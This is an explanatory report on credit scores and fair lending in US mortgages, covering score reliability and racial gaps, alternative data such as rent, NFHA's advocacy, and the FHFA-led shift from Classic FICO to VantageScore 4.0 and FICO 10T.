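Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in risk. Suppose the average score is 650, and a borrower whose true level is 750 also scores 750. With a reliability of 0.9, the lender's estimate is 650 + 0.9 × 100, or 740. With a reliability of 0.6, it is 710. If the lender requires an estimate of at least 720, it approves the borrower in the first case and rejects them in the second.

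Unreliable scores have the opposite effect on weak borrowers. Someone whose true level is 550 would get an estimate of 560 from the more reliable score and 590 from the less reliable one. Better information would therefore help some people and hurt others. The help to good borrowers matters most when the cutoff is above the average, because a noisy score then keeps them out.

The same formula may explain why Black borrowers did worse than their scores predicted. Suppose two people each have a score of 750, and the scores have a reliability of 0.8. One person is from a group that averages 700 and the other is from a group that averages 620. The best estimates of their true levels are 740 and 724. The second person is probably the riskier borrower, although the score isn't biased against anyone. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise can produce different default rates at the same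 score when the groups' underlying risks differ.

They estimate that making scores as accurate for minority applicants as for others would raise minority applicants' approval rate by 8 percentage points, from about 35 percent, and close about half the gap. For low-income applicants, the gain would be only 0.8 points. These figures come from a simulation based on refinancing loans, so they are less certain than the measured difference in accuracy. In the same model, lenders that relied on scores alone would wrongly reject more disadvantaged applicants, which supports Rice and Swesnik's objection to using scores in place of full underwriting.

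The model also required an estimate of the default rate among borrowers who were barely approved, which avoids the problem with average default rates. That rate was 6.9 percent for minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for others, so lenders seem to have held both groups to about the same standard. Blattner and Nelson's results support NFHA's call for better data more than they support the idea that scores systematically understate how well people of color repay.

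### How many people have no score

NFHA and many others have said that 26 million American adults are credit invisible, meaning they have no credit file. The figure is a 2010 estimate from a 2015 CFPB report, and it was much too high because the data left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) puts the 2010 number at 13.5 million and the 2020 number at 7.0 million, or 2.7 percent of adults.

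Most of these people still had no score. The CFPB now estimates that 12.7 percent of adults were unscorable in 2010, revised from its original figure of 8.3 percent. In 2020, 9.8 percent were unscorable. Including the credit invisible, who have no credit file, about 32 million adults had no score that year. Most of them already had a file, and some of those files contained an unpaid debt, so adding rent payments would not give everyone a clean record.

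The correction has no breakdown by race. In the 2016 Freddie Mac figures, 21 percent of Black adults had no score, compared with 12 percent of white adults.

A missing score can also hurt a couple when only one partner has a score. Perry and Schnare describe lenders advising such couples to apply in the name of the partner with the score. If the two earn the same amount, leaving one income off the application doubles the couple's debt relative to income. They may then exceed the lender's limit even though they can afford the loan.

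### Rent and bank records

Alternative data might help these borrowers, and rent payments are the most obvious data to add first. Rice called for rent reporting because she believed nontraditional payment records could give underserved groups better access to safe credit. The Federal Reserve economists had suggested something similar in 2007, mainly to help recent immigrants. Rice's proposed ban on negative-only reporting would also protect tenants by preventing landlords from reporting only those who fell behind.

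The HUD study *Potential Impacts of Credit Reporting Public Housing Rental Payment Data* added public housing tenants' rent records to their credit files and recalculated their scores under FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. The preliminary results suggested that more tenants would have a score and more would have a good one, but that some tenants' scores would fall. The results may not apply to private renters, who still owe their full rent if they lose work, whereas public housing rent usually depends on income and can fall.

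Perry and Schnare favor using alternative data on rent, utility and phone payments, along with broad measures from bank accounts such as savings and monthly cash flow. They oppose using detailed spending records, because where people shop can reveal their race or sex. They are most critical of social media data, which may reflect the finances of a person's friends more than the person's own. They want Congress to ban most nonfinancial personal data from lending decisions and to override state laws that prevent companies from sharing rent and utility records.

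Their comparison guides the choice of which data would be fair and appropriate to use. It assumes that the data can predict repayment, so it doesn't show how much more accurate rent or bank records would make scores. Better scores would also solve only part of the problem. In 2019, lenders rejected 15.9 percent of Black mortgage applicants and 7.0 percent of white applicants, and the most common reason for rejection in every group was too much debt relative to income.

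The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2024) warns that rent reporting can do enormous harm to struggling tenants unless it includes only positive information. A tenant who falls a month behind and catches up may now have no mark on any credit file, but with full reporting, that month could make it harder to get a loan. NFHA's argument about lenders also applies to landlords, since a missed rent payment may reflect the landlord's conduct, such as a refusal to make repairs.

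NCLC also doubts that any financial data can eliminate racial gaps in scores. It puts the typical Black family's wealth at $44,900, compared with $285,000 for the typical white family, and people with smaller savings are more likely to miss rent as well as loan payments. It would rather shorten the time that negative entries stay on a credit file to three years and design scoring models specifically to reduce racial disparities.

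Reporting only on-time rent would protect tenants who fall behind, but lenders would learn less from it. If a credit file showed no rent payments, the tenant might have missed them or the landlord might not report them. The protection could weaken as more landlords took part, because lenders would have more reason to suspect that a tenant with no rent record had fallen behind.

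## The campaign to replace Classic FICO at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

NFHA has pressed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to adopt newer credit scores since 2014, because most mortgage lenders follow the two companies' requirements. Lenders can now use one newer model, VantageScore 4.0, and Classic FICO has a retirement date. NFHA has made much less progress on its requests for a strict fair lending test and lower fees.

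### Option 3

In 2015 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began comparing Classic FICO with two newer models, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. FICO is an independent company, while the three credit bureaus jointly own VantageScore. In December 2017, FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) asked the public to comment on four options:

1. Require one of the new scores on every loan.
2. Require both.
3. Let each lender choose one, and commit to it for a fixed period such as a year.
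4. Require one, and accept the other when a borrower has no score under the first.

The fixed period in Option 3 was a safeguard against lenders choosing between the two models loan by loan. The models often give the same borrower different scores, so a lender with that choice might always submit the higher one. The Enterprises would then charge too little for the risk.

VantageScore, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, urged people in *An Overview of Option 3 Lender Choice* to endorse that option before the March 30, 2018 deadline, calling it the only one that allowed developers to compete. The National Fair Housing Alliance and UnidosUS (2018), a Latino civil rights organization, endorsed Option 3 on March 29. They believed newer scores would let the Enterprises serve more people and would reduce discriminatory effects. They also asked FHFA to look at VantageScore 4.0 and at FICO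 XD 2, which draws on phone and utility bills. They conceded that Option 2 would make it easier for the Enterprises to compare the models, since every loan would come with both scores.

FHFA had seen "only marginal benefits" in the Enterprises' tests. The Enterprises' underwriting software, which also considers income and savings, predicted default better than any credit score alone. NFHA and UnidosUS replied that the tests largely left out people who borrowed outside the mainstream market, who stood to gain most from a new score. The Enterprises had measured accuracy on loans they had already bought, and coverage on applications that lenders had sent them. The two groups wanted FHFA to add loans that lenders had kept on their own books and loans from community development lenders to the tests, and to run live pilots.

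They were right about coverage, but the effect on accuracy is harder to predict. A lender that approves someone with a Classic FICO score of 630 has often seen something reassuring, such as large savings. The borrowers at 630 in the Enterprises' data are therefore safer than people at 630 generally, which makes Classic FICO look worse at identifying risk than it is. This affects a new score less, because lenders didn't use it to choose the borrowers. Several commenters later warned FHFA that new scores can look more accurate than old ones for reasons like this. The tests may have overstated the new models' advantage for most borrowers, as well as understating how much they could help those who had been excluded.

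FHFA never chose among the four options. More than 100 people and organizations responded, and a central theme was that using several scores would cause more trouble than it was worth. In May 2018 Congress ordered FHFA to write standards for approving score models, and the agency put off its decision until it had written them.

### NFHA and the 2019 approval rule

FHFA's proposed rule, *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2018), called for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to assess each model twice. They would first test the score alone for accuracy, reliability and integrity, then study how it would affect their business and the mortgage market. The proposal addressed fair lending only in the second assessment and in a certification by the model's developer.

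In March 2019 the National Fair Housing Alliance (2019) asked FHFA to make fair lending a fifth criterion in the first assessment, so that a model could not pass without meeting it. Under its proposal, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would check whether any variable, or combination of variables, stood in for race, and whether the model's weights produced discriminatory results. They would also check whether the model predicted risk accurately for underserved groups and whether its discriminatory effect could be reduced.

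FHFA's final rule, *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019), did not add the criterion. It kept the developer's certification and the later study, which must compare a new model's fair lending impact with that of the model in use. FHFA also told the Enterprises to consider access to credit but did not prescribe a testing method.

The certification is easy to satisfy. A developer must state that no characteristic in the model is based directly on a protected trait or "highly correlated solely with" one. Black borrowers may be more likely to have finance company loans, but those loans may also help predict default, so a developer could include them and still sign. The comparison in the business study is stricter, though the rule sets no limit on how large a disparity may be. The rule also refers to fair lending law as it stands at the time, so the CFPB's 2026 rule on ECOA may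 have narrowed what the Enterprises have to examine, although disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act still applies.

NFHA did better on a separate issue. The proposal would have barred any score developer that shared an owner with a supplier of its data, which would have excluded VantageScore, a company owned by the credit bureaus. FHFA worried that the bureaus might use their control of credit files and of the prices lenders pay for scores to favor VantageScore. NFHA called the restriction "impractical, untenable" and said it would reduce competition. It pointed out that VantageScore had stopped counting paid medical collections after finding that they did little to predict repayment, and that FICO later made the same change.

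That example supports the case for competition, but NFHA's comparison with insurance companies, which build scores from their own data, is weaker. An insurer does not usually control the data its rivals need, whereas FICO needs the bureaus' data for every score it sells. FHFA dropped the restriction anyway because Congress had not excluded any developer, and it left the Enterprises to consider the effects of each model on competition.

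In the same letter, Rice told FHFA that NFHA was working with credit model developers to make their systems less discriminatory. She did not name the developers or mention any funding from them.

### What the newer models count

The models that FHFA eventually approved, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, are a generation newer than those in its 2017 request. Both use trended data, which records how a person's balances have changed. Suppose two people each owe $3,000 on a credit card, but one has paid the balance down from $8,000 and the other has run it up from $500. Classic FICO uses the same $3,000 balance for both, while the newer models also factor in how each balance changed.

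| | Classic FICO | VantageScore 4.0 | FICO 10T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances | Latest figure | Trend over time | Trend over time |
| Rent, if in the credit file | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Paid collections | Counted | Ignored | Ignored |
| Medical collections | Same as other debts | Ignored | Count less if unpaid |
| History needed for a score | An account at least six months old, and one reported in the past six months | No minimum age or number of accounts | Same as Classic FICO |

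The rent provision does little for now because so few landlords report rent payments. The changes to medical debt probably help more people immediately. NFHA and UnidosUS expected them to matter most to underserved borrowers, who are more likely to lack adequate health insurance.

The last row shows the main difference between the two new models. Someone who opened a first credit card three months ago can have a VantageScore but not a FICO score. FICO presents its minimum as a strength of 10T, calling it "trusted and proven." VantageScore can also score a person whose file contains only an unpaid collection, though that score is unlikely to help them get a mortgage.

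In 2018 NFHA and UnidosUS cited VantageScore's claim that its version 4.0 could score another 30 to 35 million people. They had also seen estimates from VantageScore and FICO of how many more people might qualify for a mortgage. VantageScore estimated 2.6 to 2.8 million, while FICO estimated at most 113,000, or 21,200 if lenders required a score of 700.

FICO and VantageScore counted different people. Both started with newly scored consumers at 620 or above, but FICO included only those with at least two open accounts, which ruled out many people with thin files. VantageScore had no such requirement, but it excluded people with recent serious delinquencies and those who couldn't afford a median-priced home in their zip code. Each company's assumptions favored its own product, and neither company broke down its estimate by race.

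A new score may also change fewer approvals than these estimates suggest. By 2017, both Enterprises had already adapted their software to evaluate people without scores. Fannie Mae's software assessed risk from the credit file and used the score only to check that borrowers met a minimum, a requirement it has since dropped. NFHA says it contributed to Fannie Mae's earlier decision to remove certain outside scores from that software. A VantageScore can still enable a borrower to meet a lender's own minimum, but its clearest effect is on the price of the loan.

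### NFHA's objection to the fees

A borrower with no score pays the fee for the lowest score band, which is 2.75 percent with 20 percent down, or $8,800 on a $320,000 loan. A borrower with a score of 700 would pay half that. In 2018, when the fees were higher, NFHA and UnidosUS complained that they could add as much as 3.25 percent of the loan amount.

The two groups suggested that people who had paid rent on time for two years, and whose mortgage payment would not be much higher than their rent, might repay as reliably as borrowers with scores of 780. If so, these renters should pay the same fee as those borrowers, which today would save them $7,600 on that loan. The groups had no loan data to show that such renters would repay as reliably, which was one reason they wanted pilots.

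They also blamed the fees and outdated scores for how few loans to borrowers of color the Enterprises bought. In 2015, Black borrowers accounted for 3.12 percent of the loans the Enterprises bought and Hispanic borrowers for 7.46 percent, while Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 and 17 percent of the population. These low shares don't isolate the effect of fees, because differences in income and wealth also affect who buys a home, and many borrowers with small down payments use Federal Housing Administration loans instead.

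When other commenters asked FHFA in 2019 to abolish the fees, the agency answered that the fees compensate the Enterprises for risk and that pricing was outside the scope of the rule. NFHA welcomed the approval of the two new models in 2022 but continued to object to LLPAs. A better score can move a borrower into a cheaper band, but the system still charges people more for having less wealth or a damaged credit history.

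### From approval to use

FHFA (2022) approved both models on October 24, 2022, saying they were more accurate and more inclusive. Lenders were to supply both scores for every loan when available, which was closer to Option 2 than to the option NFHA wanted. In the 2019 rule, FHFA had expected the industry to need up to 24 months after an approval. FHFA (2024) set the change for the last quarter of 2025.

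In July 2025, FHFA's new director, Bill Pulte, abandoned the plan to require both scores and said lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. NFHA had asked for lender choice seven years earlier, but Pulte's main argument was about FICO's prices. He says FICO has raised the price of a score by 1,800 percent since 2020 (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*).

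The rollout began in April 2026, when FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) announced that the Enterprises and the Federal Housing Administration were implementing both new models. Only VantageScore was ready at the Enterprises. Fifty lenders began using it in May, and Pulte opened it to all lenders on September 4. Fannie Mae reported that 37 percent of the conventional applications created in its software that month included a VantageScore.

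Fewer loans have reached investors with a VantageScore. VantageScore says its share of newly securitized mortgages rose from 5 percent in September to over 20 percent in October (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). The size of the jump is uncertain, because Bolivar reports a share of more than 9 percent for the fifty-lender phase that had just ended. Some lenders remain doubtful. A 44-year industry veteran quoted in Once (2026), *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*, expects the score to take a long time to become standard.

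FICO 10T is further behind. FICO agreed only in December 2025 to release historical scores, which lenders and investors need in order to see how a model would have rated past borrowers. The Enterprises published them in July 2026 for loans acquired from April 2013 through September 2025. The scores again cover only loans the Enterprises had bought, the same gap NFHA complained about in 2018. They can show how 10T would have ranked accepted borrowers, but not how many rejected applicants it would have helped.

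On November 24, FHFA, which now operates as US Federal Housing, set target dates of December 2027 for a FICO 10T pilot and September 2028 for full use. Classic FICO would then be retired, according to *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026). If the agency meets these targets, FICO 10T will have taken almost six years to go from approval to general use. Meanwhile, VantageScore has already released version 5.0, as Finkelstein (2026) notes in *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*. The Federal Housing Administration will accept both approved models for new cases sooner, from January 1, 2027.

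### Choosing the higher score

FHFA worried in 2017 that lenders would pick whichever score was higher, and that is now a practical problem. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) quotes an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, who describes borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. On a $320,000 loan with 20 percent down, using the VantageScore would cut the fee by at least $1,600.

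Always choosing the higher score makes borrowers as a group look safer than they are, even though it may be the more accurate score for a particular borrower. Suppose each model is equally likely to rate a borrower 20 points too high or 20 points too low, and the two models' errors are unrelated. A borrower who deserves a 700 will get either 680 or 720 from each. One model's scores will average 700, but the higher of the two scores will average 710, because at least one will be 720 three times out of four. The Enterprises would undercharge for risk and would have to absorb the cost or raise fees for other borrowers.

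In 2017 FHFA expected to guard against this with separate fee schedules and the fixed commitment period. VantageScore loans had a separate schedule, with the 20-point adjustment, until October 2026. For loans settled or issued since October 1, both scores use the Classic FICO schedule, so a loan with a VantageScore of 720 is now charged the fee for 720 instead of 700. Pulte said having two schedules made "zero sense." But the same number can represent different levels of risk under different models. FHFA had warned that no fixed adjustment could convert between FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0 scores, because the models rank people differently.

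Lenders don't appear to be bound by anything like a year-long commitment either. Rocket Mortgage's broker division offers both scores, and Pennymac requires both scores for VantageScore loans it buys from other lenders.

The choice of scores mostly benefits borrowers while it remains available. Ali Ault, a loan originator quoted by Once, says people with thicker credit files, herself included, can score lower on VantageScore 4.0 than on Classic FICO. Lenders can currently use Classic FICO for these borrowers, who will have to rely on one of the newer scores after it is retired.

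### Whether the new scores narrow racial gaps

Most of the evidence on savings comes from companies that benefit from the change. VantageScore estimates that full adoption would save the mortgage market nearly $1 billion in the first year. Rocket says borrowers who saved money with the new score saved an average of $1,600 at closing, but that average leaves out everyone who saved nothing. Neither figure is broken down by race.

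The 2020 research on individuals' scores is more useful here because it used VantageScore 4.0 itself. It found that average scores for white and Black Americans were nearly 100 points apart, so a very large gap remained even with trended data and a lower weight on medical debt. The research doesn't show whether that gap is smaller than under Classic FICO. VantageScore stopped counting medical collections altogether in 2022, which may have narrowed the gap somewhat.

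The pricing change in October may even have widened the gap in fees. With 20 percent down, a buyer with the median white score of 743 used to pay a fee of 1.25 percent and now pays 0.875 percent. A buyer with the median Black score still pays the maximum of 2.75 percent. On a $320,000 loan, the difference between their fees has grown from $4,800 to $6,000.

These medians again overstate what actual borrowers pay. Black and Hispanic borrowers with VantageScores in the middle bands also pay less than before. But borrowers whose scores were already below 640 don't benefit from the change, and Black adults are much more likely to be in that group.

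Two other effects could work in the opposite direction. Black adults are more likely to have no score, so they may benefit more from VantageScore's looser minimum requirements for scoring, if the new scores are high enough to lower their fees. And because scores tend to be less accurate for minority applicants, as Blattner and Nelson found with an earlier VantageScore model, two models' scores for them may differ more often. Using the higher score would then help them more than it helps other borrowers, but it would make fees less accurate overall. Measuring these effects would require both scores for the same applicants, including those lenders rejected, along with their race and the fees they were charged.

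### Searching for less discriminatory models

NFHA has asked for more than approval of newer models. In its 2019 letter, it asked FHFA to check whether a model's discriminatory effect could be reduced. It later called for a search for less discriminatory alternatives, both in its 2022 framework for auditing algorithms and in testimony to Congress in 2024.

Developers can do such a search while building a score. A developer can usually produce many models that predict default about equally well but use different variables or weights. Suppose the most accurate one ranks 80.0 percent of pairs of borrowers correctly, and a lender using it would approve 70 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. Another ranks 79.9 percent correctly and would lead to approval rates of 70 and 50 percent. A developer interested only in accuracy would choose the first model and might never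 notice the second. NFHA wants developers to look for models like the second and use them.

How much a search would achieve with ordinary credit files is uncertain. When Federal Reserve economists rebuilt their scoring model to remove racial proxies, each group's average score barely changed. But they were not looking for the model with the smallest gap between groups at a given level of accuracy, so their result does not rule out a better alternative. A search that included rent or bank account data would have more models to choose from.

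After the initial round of approvals, FHFA's 2019 rule requires a new credit score model to be more accurate than the one already in use. A model that predicted default equally well with a smaller racial gap would fail that test, even though it could satisfy the third step of a disparate-impact case.
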